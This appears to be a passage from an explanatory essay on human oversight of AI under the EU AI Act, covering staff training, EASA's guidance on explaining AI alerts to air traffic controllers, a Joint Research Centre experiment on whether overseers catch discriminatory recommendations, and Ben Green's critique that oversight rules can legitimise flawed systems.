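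*AI literacy*, guidance from the German regulator Bundesnetzagentur, suggests training in three stages: the basics of data and AI, then the organisation's own systems and their risks, then each person's role. It recommends keeping records, but organisations don't need certificates or a standard course. This advice is sensible, but the training experiments suggest that an employer with only a few hours for training should use most of them for the third stage, working through real cases from the system that staff will be checking. An introductory video on machine learning might satisfy Article 4, but it is unlikely to help staff notice when the system has misread a CV.

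The Commission still has to publish practical examples of how to comply with Article 4, and the legislators also want it to have support for the high-risk duties ready in time. The Spanish AI supervisory agency, AESIA, has already written a guideline on Article 14.

### Explaining AI to pilots and air traffic controllers

The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) gives more detailed guidance than Article 14 on when an explanation should appear and how long it should be. The 2024 edition of its concept paper on AI is for companies that want to provide AI systems to pilots, controllers and other users. These companies have to work out what explanation each relevant output needs.

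The table uses an invented example of software that warns an air traffic controller that two aircraft will come too close in four minutes and suggests turning one of them.

| | EASA's guidance | For the controller |
|---|---|---|
| Content | Clear reasons that let the user judge whether the output is appropriate, with a sign of how reliable it is | "Turn flight A left 20°. Conflict with flight B in 4 minutes. Reliability: high" |
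| Level of detail | Suit it to the task, the situation and the user's expertise, and give more on request | One line at first, with the rejected alternatives a click away |
| Timing | Suit it to the urgency of the situation and the user's needs | The line appears with the suggestion, and a full record is available after the shift |
| Training | Teach users what to do when the system reports low confidence or conditions outside those it was designed for | Practise taking over when a storm produces unusual traffic |

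The controller can check the one-line reason against the radar display in a few seconds. A list of twenty weighted factors might be more complete, but it would take too long to read with four minutes left. Facts that are the same every day, such as the kinds of traffic the software handles badly, belong in training. The guidance is only a design standard, and following it doesn't prove that controllers will catch more errors.

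EASA is extending this work to systems that act with less supervision. Its proposed third edition, released for comment in June 2026, covers "advanced automation", where the user may be working remotely or not be present at all (EASA, 2026). An absent user can't assess an explanation before the system acts, so designers have to rely more on testing, limits set in advance and records for later review.

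The AI Act's high-risk requirements apply to aviation indirectly, because the Commission must take them into account when it makes aviation rules. EASA proposed detailed specifications for this purpose in November 2025. Halldale's *Navigating the Runway* reports that a second proposal will connect these specifications to existing aviation regulations.

In a paper for a September 2026 conference, EASA (2026) warns that putting a human in the loop is not enough by itself. It suggests that authorities ask whether the person's expected role is realistic in abnormal conditions as well as normal ones. It also proposes that some AI tools may not need formal qualification if people fully and independently verify their output. It is then important to check that this verification really happens.

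### Do overseers stop discrimination?

Article 14 is based on the assumption that people with the right information and controls can reduce the harm a system does. The Joint Research Centre, the European Commission's in-house science service, tested part of this assumption in an experiment published in 2025. In it, 1,400 human resources and banking professionals from Italy and Germany made hiring or lending decisions with recommendations from an AI. The researchers compared an AI they had programmed to be fair with a generic one that discriminated.

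The professionals were just as likely to follow the discriminatory AI as the fair one, and their oversight did not prevent discrimination. With the fair AI, their choices were less biased by gender, although their own prejudices still affected those choices. In interviews afterwards, they put their company's interests ahead of fairness. The interviews also showed that they needed guidance on when to override a recommendation.

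Discrimination is hard to catch one case at a time, as Amsterdam's welfare model showed. A bank that wants its recruiters to prevent discrimination should therefore regularly give them, or a colleague with the authority to suspend the system, figures on whom the AI recommends.

The experiment compared two kinds of AI rather than trained and untrained overseers, so it can't show how much Article 26 training would help. A course built around examples of biased rankings might help. But the experiment suggests that making the AI fairer reduces discrimination more reliably than asking people to notice that it is unfair.

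### Can oversight rules legitimise bad systems?

Ben Green, a researcher at the University of Michigan, argued in 2022 that rules requiring human oversight can do harm. He examined 41 policies on governments' use of algorithms and argued that people mostly can't do what the policies expect of them, because they are poor at judging an algorithm's output and deciding when to override it. He also argued that the policies make flawed algorithms look acceptable. An agency can answer complaints about a biased tool by pointing to the official who makes the final decision, and that official may then take the blame for faults in a system they didn't choose or design.

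Green proposes instead to put the burden on the institution. Before using an algorithm, an agency would have to justify why the algorithm is suitable for the decision at all and provide evidence that the proposed human oversight works. The public and its representatives could then review the agency's case and reject it.

Gaube and colleagues support human oversight but accept much of the diagnosis. They warn that badly designed oversight creates an illusion of control when people are responsible for preventing harm but lack the means to do so. They propose designing the whole arrangement better, with people who look for patterns over time as well as people who check single outputs.

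A defender of the AI Act can reply that it doesn't depend on overseers alone. Providers of high-risk systems must also manage risks, check the quality of their data and test for accuracy. Article 14 describes oversight as a way to deal with risks, particularly those that persist despite these other requirements. The Joint Research Centre's results support putting those requirements first, since fairer software did more to reduce gender bias than the people checking it. The duties to give overseers training and authority also address part of Green's concern that officials take the blame for decisions they can't influence.

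The reply is weaker on evidence, because none of the three articles explicitly obliges anyone to measure how many errors the overseers catch. A bank could have clear instructions, a stop button and full training records while its recruiters accept nearly every wrong ranking. Article 14 does require that people can "effectively" oversee the system, and a strict regulator might interpret this as a demand for proof.

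The bank could find this out before the software goes live by testing its recruiters with planted mistakes. If trained recruiters with enough time still miss most of the mistakes, the bank shouldn't count their review as a safeguard. It would need to fix the software, use it for something less important or go without it.
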